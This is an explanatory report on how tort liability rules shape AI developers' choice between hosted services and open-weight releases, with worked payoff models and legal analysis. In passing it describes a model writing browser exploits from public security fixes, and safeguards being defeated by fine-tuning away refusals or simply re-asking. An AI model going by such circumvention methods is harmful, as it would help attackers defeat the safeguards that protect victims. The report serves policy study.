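# How liability rules affect whether advanced AI is offered as a hosted service or released as downloadable weights

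## Hosted services, released weights and the rules on who pays for harm

A company can provide an advanced AI model to others in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers, or a partner's, and sell access to it as a hosted service. Or it can publish the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models as hosted services. Several Chinese companies, and recently Amazon, have released the weights of theirs.

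Liability rules determine who must pay when a model contributes to harm. A developer has far more control over a model on its own servers than over a copy on someone else's, so the same rule can create different expected costs for hosted services and released weights. A developer that anticipates those costs has a reason to prefer one form over the other, depending on the rule. In the United States, most of these rules come from tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls the present regulation of AI development "anemic" and expects tort law to govern most of its risks until legislatures do more.

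### One attack, two routes

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the fixes reach users' machines. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws they closed, then wrote attacks on browsers that did not yet have the fixes. It compromised six recent Firefox releases, and an attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

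Suppose a thief actually does this to the staff of an accounting firm, gets into client accounts and causes $5 million in losses. Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3 and also publishes its weights, so the thief could use the hosted service or download the weights.

If the model is offered as a hosted service, the thief opens an account, and every request and answer passes through Z.ai's machines, where the company can log them. The accounting firm could sue the thief and Z.ai. If the thief used a coding app that another business had built on GLM-5.3, the firm could also sue that business, which is a downstream deployer (a person or firm that builds on another's model and puts the result to use). If the weights are released, the thief downloads them, rents some chips and runs the model there, and Z.ai sees nothing after the download. The firm can still sue the thief, and it can sue Z.ai for publishing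 the file. It may also be able to sue whoever removed the model's refusals and uploaded the altered copy, the website that stored the copy, or the cloud company that rented out the chips. Mozilla could be a defendant in either lawsuit.

Someone who can be sued may well win the case. But the thief, the obvious person to pay, is often unidentified, abroad or out of money, so the victim looks for somebody else to sue.

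Hosting does not prevent such attacks. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from February 2026 that a hacker used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, to steal sensitive Mexican data. GLM-5.3's safeguards would have done little to stop the hacker either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

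### What weights are, and what a host controls

In the equation y = 3x + 1, the 3 and the 1 are fixed numbers that turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of such numbers, known as weights and arranged in tables called matrices. A computer converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another and turns the result back into text. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are right. Engineers do not choose the individual weights, and reading them reveals little about what the model will do.

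Once a model is trained, its weights can be copied like any other file. A copy works as well as the original, although running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning and needs far less data and computing than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing requests for attack code.

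"Open-weight" is the accurate term for a model whose developer has published the weights, whether or not the developer has released anything else. People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

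With a hosted service, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. People use the model through an app, and programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can add other controls, such as standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour, filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A downstream deployer can build a product on the API and sometimes fine-tune its own version of the model through it. Ramakrishnan explains that the developer still holds the fine-tuned version and can cut off access to it.

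The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model.

| Power after launch | Hosted service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can log and screen what passes through its servers | Private copies run out of its sight |
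| Suspend a user | It can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Update safeguards | It can change the filters for everyone | Whoever runs a copy decides which filters to keep |
| Correct the model | It can replace the model for all users at once | It can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | It can switch the model off | It can take down its own download page, but existing copies still work |

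Safety training is the main protection that remains after a model is downloaded, because it is built into the weights, but it is easy to remove or bypass. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A developer can also attach licence terms to the weights, which give it grounds to sue a user who breaks them, but only if it can identify that user.

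A developer may use the powers in the left-hand column badly or not at all. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights also gets everything a download would have provided.

A developer that offers a model as a hosted service can publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published.

### Structured and staged access

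Several arrangements fall between a public API and a public download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats access as a spectrum and puts the critical boundary at the point where the general public can download the weights. When access is more restricted than that, the developer keeps some operational control.

Structured access means giving different users different levels of access. When Anthropic judged in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, it gave access only to a group of trusted defenders, under the name Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI asks users to verify their identity before they use its models for riskier security work. A developer could also give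 the weights to vetted researchers under contract and offer everybody else the API. It would give up technical control over those copies but would know who held them.

Staged release spreads access out over time. In 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version of a language model first and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered API access, and released the weights last. Releasing the weights last lets a developer change its mind based on what it learns in the earlier stages, which it can't do once the weights are out. After the last stage, Z.ai was in the same position as if it had published everything on the first day, except that it knew more about the model and defenders had had some warning.

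### How close open-weight models are to the best hosted ones

The legal exposure of open-weight developers matters because their models trail proprietary ones by months rather than years. In the newest measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores each major open-weight model on a common index of ability and identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days. The best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

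Such a figure soon goes out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind hosted models when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka also compares only public models, and the developers of hosted models may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Other measurements differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index. For cyberattack skills, which the thief in the example needs, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best hosted models. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In the summer, AISI estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, and it had measured a gap of six to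 ten months through most of 2025.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. A range of three to ten months covers all of these results, and the lower half looks more likely for most purposes at the end of 2026.

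### What a claimant has to prove

In a damages claim, the claimant asks a court to make another party pay for the claimant's loss. The details vary by country and American state, but in an ordinary claim for carelessness the claimant must show that each of four things is more likely than not to be true.

The claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care to them, or to people in their position, as a supermarket does to its shoppers. The claimant must then show breach, meaning that the defendant fell short of that duty, for example by leaving spilt oil on the floor all afternoon. They must also show causation (the shopper slipped because of the oil) and loss, such as a broken wrist and a month's lost wages.

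The accounting firm would have trouble proving several of these points. Its loss is financial, and Ramakrishnan notes that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. The claim against Z.ai could therefore fail for lack of a duty, however careless the company had been and whether it hosted the model or released the weights. To prove breach, the firm would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. That might be screening requests if the model was hosted, or doing more testing before release, or not releasing it at all, if the weights were downloadable.

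To decide causation, a court first asks whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Z.ai could reply that the thief would have used another model. The court then asks whether the carelessness and the loss are linked closely enough to justify making the defendant pay. A criminal's deliberate act often breaks that link, but a hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk may still have to pay when a burglar uses them, because locking up the keys is meant to prevent burglary.

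### The liability rules

Negligence is liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has to pay for the harm, but a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked van generally does not, even if the injury is just as bad. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

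Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, and blasting is the standard example. If a demolition company takes every precaution and a blast still sends a piece of rock through a neighbour's roof, the company pays for the roof. The neighbour has to prove that the blast caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

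Product liability covers harm from defective products, and how strict it is depends on the kind of defect. If a single item is made incorrectly, such as a bottle of lemonade that explodes in a customer's hand, the manufacturer is liable however good its quality control was. If the complaint is about the design of the whole line, such as a stepladder that tips over because its base is too narrow, or about missing warnings, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative was available, which is close to a negligence test. American state courts have not clearly settled whether software, including AI models, counts as a product.

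Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong committed by another, most often an employer for an employee. If a pizza courier runs a red light on a delivery and injures a pedestrian, the pizza company pays, even if it hired and trained the courier carefully and made no mistake of its own. The company is vicariously liable only if the courier did something wrong.

The wider principle behind that result is enterprise liability, under which a business should bear the losses characteristic of its activity. A pizza company that sends out a thousand couriers a day will have some collisions every year no matter what it does, and enterprise liability treats them as a cost of its business, like flour and petrol. Vicarious liability is one form of the principle. Scholars disagree about how much of the rest of the law enterprise liability explains, and courts seldom apply it by name.

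A claimant can rely on several liability rules at once. The accounting firm could sue Z.ai for both negligence and product liability in the same lawsuit and add a claim against the coding app's maker. Each defendant would then have to work out its exposure under every rule the court might accept.

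## The developer's choice as a calculation

A developer can estimate its legal exposure before it launches a model and weigh it against what the launch will earn. A simple version of the sum, done once for hosting and once for release, is:

developer's payoff = B − (H × q × s)

B is the developer's private benefit, mostly revenue less costs. H is the expected harm, the losses the AI model causes other people in an average year, and q is the chance that a claimant can trace a loss to the model and prove it. The share of a proven loss that the law places on the developer, rather than on a deployer, a criminal or the victim, is s. If a model causes $10 million of harm a year, claimants can trace and prove half of it, and the law makes the developer pay 80% of the proven losses, the developer expects to pay $4 million a year.

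A developer can't pay more than its total assets for any one loss. If it has $50 million, a $1 billion loss costs it at most $50 million.

The economics comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) compares how the two rules change the behaviour of people who might cause accidents, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) adds the cap on assets. Neither paper is about software. The 1980 paper also leaves out limits on causation and assumes that courts judge care correctly, so q and s have to be added for the AI case.

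### A developer with two options

Suppose hosting a model would bring its developer a private benefit of $80 million a year and cause expected harm of $20 million a year. Releasing the weights would bring a benefit of $90 million a year, but expected harm would rise to $60 million because the developer would lose its control over misuse.

A free download can be worth more to a developer than a paid service if it brings in other business. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges businesses to run them on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). By August 2026 people had published more than 150,000 altered versions of Qwen, any of which might run on that cloud.

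Without liability, the developer releases the weights because release earns 90 and hosting earns 80. The additional 40 of harm from release falls on other people, so the developer doesn't count it. Under strict liability, if claimants trace every loss and the developer pays all of it, hosting is worth 60 (80 − 20) and release is worth 30 (90 − 60), so the developer hosts.

Shavell's 1980 paper gives the general reason. An injurer chooses a care level x, which is how carefully to do something, and an activity level y, which is how much of it to do. The injurer's benefit is a(x, y). Each unit of activity causes expected losses of l(x), which fall as care rises. The gain to society is:

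W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability, the injurer pays y × l(x) in damages, so its payoff equals W and whatever is best for the injurer is also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care pays no damages and picks the y that maximizes a(x, y), ignoring the accidents that happen anyway. In Shavell's example of a careful taxi driver, the fare leaves out the cost of those accidents, so passengers take too many rides and taxis hit more pedestrians. Courts could partly make up for this by demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, since the extra cost discourages the activity.

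A decision to release weights could count as either care or activity. It counts as care if a court asks whether a reasonable developer would have released the model at all, and the developer can then be found negligent for releasing it. If the court asks only how well the developer tested the model beforehand, negligence law does not limit how much a developer that tested well can release.

Liability also matters more when the victims are not customers. In Shavell's analysis, customers who know how risky a seller's product is will pay less for a riskier one, so the seller has a reason to be careful even without liability. The accounting firm never bought anything from Z.ai, so only liability could make its losses part of Z.ai's calculation.

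### Untraced harm, fault and exemptions

The example so far assumes that claimants trace every loss. Suppose instead that they trace 90% of the losses from hosting and 20% of those from release, because the developer has logs only of the hosted service. Strict liability then costs the developer 18 if it hosts and 12 if it releases, even though release causes three times as much harm. After damages, the developer is left with 62 from hosting and 78 from release, so it releases the weights.

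If claimants trace 90% of hosted losses, release pays better as long as they trace less than about 47% of losses from released models. If they trace only 20% of losses from released models, the developer prefers hosting only when they trace less than 10% of hosted losses. A law that required hosted services to keep better logs, but did nothing about released models, would therefore help victims sue and also make release more attractive.

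A negligence rule can reverse the result. If the tracing rates stay at 90% for hosting and 20% for release, but a court judges the hosting careful and the release careless, the developer pays no damages for hosting, which is now worth 80. Release still costs 12 in damages and is worth 78, so the developer hosts.

Small changes in the verdict remove that margin of 2. A developer that expects the court to judge the release careful as well will release, because release is then worth 90 and hosting 80. It may also release if it can persuade the court that its careless decision caused only part of the harm. If 20 of the 60 in harm would have happened through a hosted version anyway, the decision caused only 40. The expected payment then drops to 8, and release is worth 82.

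Exempting free releases from liability tips the developer's choice toward release. With strict liability on the hosted service and the same tracing, the developer compares 62 with 90. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) opposes such an exemption, likening it to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from claims. In Choi's view, giving something valuable to the public does not excuse the giver from taking due care.

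A law can create much the same incentive without an explicit exemption. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes that liability for an adapted open model should fall first on the deployer who adapted it, while developer and deployer share liability for AI systems that keep changing in use. If the developer's share is half for hosting and zero for release, hosting is worth 71 (80 − 9) to the developer and release is worth 90. Deployers might use the released model less because they carry the risk, which would reduce the 90, but only a large drop, of more than 19, would make hosting worth more.

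### Losses larger than the developer's assets

An expected harm of 20 a year could come from steady small losses or from a rare disaster. Suppose each form of deployment carries a 1% chance a year of a large loss, 2,000 for hosting and 6,000 for release. The expected harm is still 20 for hosting and 60 for release. But if the developer's assets are 500, it pays 500 in either disaster, so its expected liability is 5 a year for both. Even under strict liability with every loss traced, the developer compares 75 for hosting with 85 for release, and releases.

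In Shavell's example of the judgment-proof problem, someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 behaves exactly as if the liability were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it stands to lose only the $100 million. The problem affects both the decision to build and later spending on safety.

Shavell also finds that the problem is milder under negligence, because taking due care removes liability altogether. Under strict liability, care only makes an accident less likely, so there is less to gain from taking it. If every loss is traced, the invented developer hosts under strict liability only if its assets exceed 3,000. Under negligence, assets of 1,000 are enough if a court would judge hosting careful and release careless. With assets of 500, the developer releases under either rule, because it can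 expect to pay at most 5 in liability and release brings in an extra 10.

Insurance could in principle restore the incentive. An insurer that covered the whole loss and priced the policy fairly would charge 20 for hosting and 60 for release, which returns the developer to 60 against 30. But a developer with assets of 500 has little reason to buy the policy, because for release it would pay 60 to avoid an expected liability of 5. For the person with $30,000, Shavell calculates that 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward losses they would never have had to pay.

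A government could make insurance compulsory or require minimum assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement can shut out smaller firms whose activity is worthwhile. Compulsory insurance also improves safety only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is, because a customer whose premium doesn't depend on care has less reason to be careful.

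Untraced harm and limited assets both reduce what a developer pays, and writers have often treated them as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who aren't caught from those who can't pay. The two problems need different remedies. If claimants trace one in five losses from released weights, a court could in theory restore the expected payment to 60 by awarding five times the loss. A larger award would not increase the payment from a developer that has already run out of money.

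### Benefits to other people

A released model may have externalised benefits, which go to people who never pay its developer, such as a university laboratory that runs the model for free. The net benefit to society is B plus these externalised benefits minus H. Damages don't change this total because they only move money from one party to another.

Suppose the externalised benefits are 10 for hosting and 30 for release. Hosting is then worth 70 to society (80 + 10 − 20) and release is worth 60 (90 + 30 − 60), so hosting is better. If the externalised benefit of release is 50 instead, release is worth 80 and is better. Under strict liability with every loss traced, the developer gets 60 from hosting and 30 from release in both cases, so it hosts even when release would be better for society. This happens because it pays for all the harm to outsiders but receives nothing for the benefits to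 them. Shavell's proof that strict liability is efficient doesn't cover this situation, because his formula for society's gain has no term for benefits to third parties.

| Case | Hosting | Release | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: no liability | 80 | 90 | Release |
| Developer: strict liability, every loss traced | 60 | 30 | Hosting |
| Developer: strict liability, 90% of hosted and 20% of released losses traced | 62 | 78 | Release |
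| Developer: negligence, same tracing, careful hosting and careless release | 80 | 78 | Hosting |
| Developer: strict liability, same tracing, free release exempt | 62 | 90 | Release |
| Developer: strict liability, every loss traced, 1% chance of a large loss, assets of 500 | 75 | 85 | Release |
| Society: externalised benefits of 10 and 30 | 70 | 60 | Hosting |
| Society: externalised benefits of 10 and 50 | 70 | 80 | Release |

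Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to externalised benefits than the alternatives are. A court that knew all these figures could find the release reasonable when it brings outsiders 50 and careless when it brings them 30, and the developer would make the better choice each time. But a court would have to estimate benefits spread over thousands of strangers, years after the decision, and a modest error would flip the verdict. Another solution is to keep strict liability and pay developers for the outside benefits through a subsidy or a prize, but somebody would still have to estimate the same figures.

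### What the calculation leaves out

Damages are only one cost to a developer when its model causes harm. A developer whose hosted model helps a thief may lose customers even if no court orders it to pay damages, and it has to pay its lawyers even when it wins. A developer also gains less from selling access when a rival offers a similar model for free. Some developers value openness or caution enough to accept a lower payoff. Regulation adds costs even when no one is harmed, such as fines for failing to file a safety report.

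H is also harder to estimate than a single number implies, because a thief who can switch to another model may do much of the same harm anyway.

Release may not be more harmful than hosting in every respect. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) models two hackers, each of whom may be well-intentioned or malicious. Each can attack an open system at no cost, attack a closed one at some cost, or do neither. If a win is worth at least twice that cost to a malicious hacker, a hacker who succeeds is more likely to be malicious when the system is closed than when it is open. This doesn't show that closed systems are broken into more often. The result also concerns flaws in the system itself, whereas the accounting firm's trouble came from a model that worked as its user wished.

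The calculation also leaves out time, since the invented developer chooses once and cannot stage the release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats timing as the main decision. A laboratory can release a model to defenders and attackers together, give defenders a head start, or keep it from both. A longer head start protects defenders better, but each round of delay costs the laboratory a fixed amount. Adding liability would probably lengthen the head start if courts treated a head start as evidence of care.

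### Formal models of openness

Economists have mostly studied liability and openness separately. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest equivalent to the exemption case. In its model, a regulator announces an openness threshold, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty, p, for any model below it. The developer and a deployer agree how to split revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the deployer decides how much to spend on improving it. Improvement is cheaper for the deployer when the model is more open. A more open developer gives up direct revenue but gains some reputation.

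With no penalty, developers of strong models tend to keep them closed, because such models sell well without anyone else's improvements. Developers of weak models often open them partway to get the deployer's help. A penalty changes a closed developer's mind only if it reaches:

p = θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

Here δ is the developer's share of revenue, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the deployer's work, ε is the reputational gain from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01, the threshold is halfway up the scale, and the model's total revenue is 1. The penalty must then be about 0.7 to get the developer to open the model. Below that level, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so it is worse off and the model is no more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both very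 high, the developer withdraws the model. For weak models, regulation in a middle range leaves both the developer and the deployer better off.

The penalty in that model is a regulatory cost that stays the same however much harm the AI model does. An exemption from damages is worth more to a developer the more harm it expects to pay for, so the developers with the most dangerous models would be the most tempted by it. Qiu and colleagues can't account for this because they assume that openness and performance are generally good and leave safety risks for later work.

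Xu and colleagues show why B may change when the law does. In their model, a developer sets a licence fee and a level of openness, a deployer adapts the model, and a rival developer arrives in the second period. Openness makes adaptation cheaper in the first period, but some of what the developer publishes also helps the deployer move to the rival. Experience with the first model discourages switching, because a deployer that has spent a year learning its quirks is reluctant to start again.

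When that experience matters little, the developer charges a high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. When it matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep the deployer. When it matters a great deal, the developer lowers the fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it, which lets the developer be fairly open again. A rule requiring full openness could undermine this last strategy. The developer could no longer keep the deployer, so it would raise the fee before the deployer left, and the deployer might do less with a fully open model than with a partly open one. The result weakens if experience with one model carries over to another.

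Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data to estimate the benefits of release, combining records from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, with the models' documentation. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to gains that come later, when developers can use what others have learned from the open model to build a better one. To estimate these gains, they assume that developers chose the most profitable level of openness and calculate how large the gains must have been to justify that choice. A developer that released its weights out of conviction, or because it expected no lawsuits, could therefore look the same in the data as one that expected large future gains.

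Another economic model, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), sets s, the developer's share of the loss, to zero. In it, a developer hosts an AI model for several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a chatbot, and only the businesses pay for accidents. The stated reason is that a developer doesn't fully control how others deploy its model. That reasoning fits released weights better than a hosted service.

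*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a case in which a developer invests in a general-purpose model's safety, a deployer then adds its own investment, and a regulator can set a minimum for either. A co-author explains in Fast Company that a rule aimed only at the deployer can lead the developer to invest less, so that the finished product is no safer even though the deployer invests more. This rule is a safety standard, but a liability law that sent every claim to the deployer could have the same effect. With released weights, the deployer would also have no way to make the developer fix the original model.

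## Negligence and strict liability compared

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to take most of its care before release. It can test the model, leave dangerous material out of the training data, give defenders a head start, or decide not to publish. A negligence claim over released weights will therefore usually be about the testing or the decision to publish. The law professors Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about whether courts will examine that decision. Weil expects them to look only at the precautions and wants strict liability instead. Ramakrishnan expects them to examine the decision as well and prefers negligence.

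### Publishing the weights as the careless act

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a powerful model without checking how criminals might use it and without effective safeguards. A criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal could not have done this without the model, or if the model had had effective safeguards. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing American law.

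If a criminal misuses a hosted model, the claimant can easily name the missing precaution, such as a filter on requests for attack code. If the company published the weights, it can reply that the criminal would have removed any safeguard, so the claimant has to argue that a reasonable developer would not have published the model, or would have waited. Courts already accept similar arguments in other settings. For example, someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend may be liable for the crash even if the car had no defect.

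Courts also consider common industry practice, but following it is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found the owner careless because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An open-weight developer therefore can't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that its competitors publish similar models.

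### Crimes by strangers

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts increasingly hold that someone else's crime relieves a defendant of responsibility only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI developers will find it hard to call misuse unforeseeable, because many of them publicly warn about it. Z.ai, for example, helped write a framework warning that safety training is easy to undo, and it had security partners test GLM-5.3 before release. If the accounting firm overcame the rule against claims for purely financial loss, its lawyers could use both facts to argue that Z.ai foresaw attacks like the thief's.

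Foreseeable harm doesn't always lead to liability, though. Car dealers know that some customers will drive badly, but courts have ruled that dealers have no duty to check for a valid licence. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, which advises judges to consider public policy before they send such claims to a jury. The Restatement gives the retail sale of cars and guns as examples of socially accepted business. A judge who sees the publication of weights the same way can rule that the developer owed no duty, and the claim then fails no matter how foreseeable the crime was.

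State courts have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement over AI. A 2005 federal law also protects gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, distinguishes AI from guns on the ground that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. This distinction is good for hosted models but much weaker for released weights, because whoever runs a copy can remove the safeguards. A released model is therefore closer to a gun, which could help the developer, who can say that no safer design was available, or hurt the developer, because the only effective precaution left was to keep the weights private.

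Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can cover a developer that fails to protect its weights from theft. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm done by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to have a comparable responsibility. It would be odd if a developer were liable when a criminal stole the weights from a badly protected server, but never when it gave the same weights to everyone, including the criminal. The best defence of that difference is that publication, unlike theft, also benefits many honest users.

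### Changes made by other people

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a university the weights of its newest model under a commercial agreement. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may be liable, but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Holding the developer strictly liable could discourage it from sharing its models for valuable work like this.

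For similar reasons, courts have protected makers of non-defective components from liability. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might be used with its own. A foundation model is even harder to insure because other people can adapt it to almost any task.

The university is an unusually easy case, however, because the developer chose the recipient, knew the purpose and could set conditions in a contract. The arrangement is really structured access. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example is protected because it had no reason to suspect the university. A developer that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them, but it can be almost certain that somebody will remove the refusals. It therefore lacks that protection for deliberate misuse, though it may still have it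 for an honest downloader's careless work.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says that if a terrorist group built a bioweapon with an altered version of an open model from Meta, a victim could plausibly hold Meta liable. How much someone must alter a model before liability shifts from the original developer remains unsettled. An early draft of California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over the liability, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes as a real problem.

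Some effects of publication are too indirect to support any liability claim. In another of Weil's examples, Chinese laboratories learn from Meta's published model and catch up with the leaders. Under pressure, OpenAI rushes its next model and causes an accident. No court would make Meta pay for that accident, even though its release raised the risk. Weil concludes that open release may need some direct regulation as well as liability.

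### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system given how little anyone knew about making it safe. Courts are just as narrow in car accident cases. When an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle.

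Suppose OpenAI had done all the standard testing before it released GPT-5, and someone then got past the safeguards and ran an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Weil argues that standard precautions don't remove most of the danger, because nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. For some models, the responsible choice may be to wait until safety techniques improve. If a court examines only the developer's techniques, negligence gives the developer no reason to wait. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm that remains after it has taken every known precaution, so it has a reason to delay release and look for new precautions.

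Weil would apply strict liability to AI through the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which already covers blasting and keeping wild animals. Courts applying it consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time, fits several of these factors, since few companies develop it and the possible harm is very large. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, supports the same classification on the ground that AI's creators admit they don't know what their technology can do.

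Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability for AI in general because a treadmill with AI in it is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. That is a good reason not to apply one rule to every product that contains AI, but Weil's proposal covers only frontier systems. Henderson would address potential catastrophes through legislation written for each field.

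### Would it cover a download?

Courts have generally refused to apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to companies that sell dangerous products. Ramakrishnan cites decisions and legal guidance that attribute the danger of guns to their improper use rather than their sale. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely impose strict liability on a manufacturer after the dangerous object has left its control.

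This limit could turn Weil's proposal against its purpose. If courts declared frontier AI abnormally dangerous but kept the existing limit, strict liability could apply to hosting, where the developer keeps control, and not to release. The invented developer, with every loss traced, would then get 60 from hosting and 90 from release (instead of 30), so it would publish. (A court might also decide that a hosted model's user, rather than its developer, carries on the dangerous activity, in which case the developer would escape strict liability either way.)

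A legislature could avoid this by explicitly addressing the release of weights in the law. The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, recommended strict liability for malicious use of stolen systems and open-sourced weights, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would also become harder to apply over time, because the Restatement's latest version excludes activities in common use. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build them. Open-weight releases speed up this spread, because anyone with enough hardware can run the published model. Each release could therefore make it slightly harder to apply strict liability to the next one.

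### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil argues that some AI failures come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. In these cases, Weil writes, "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because a court can't identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the failure.

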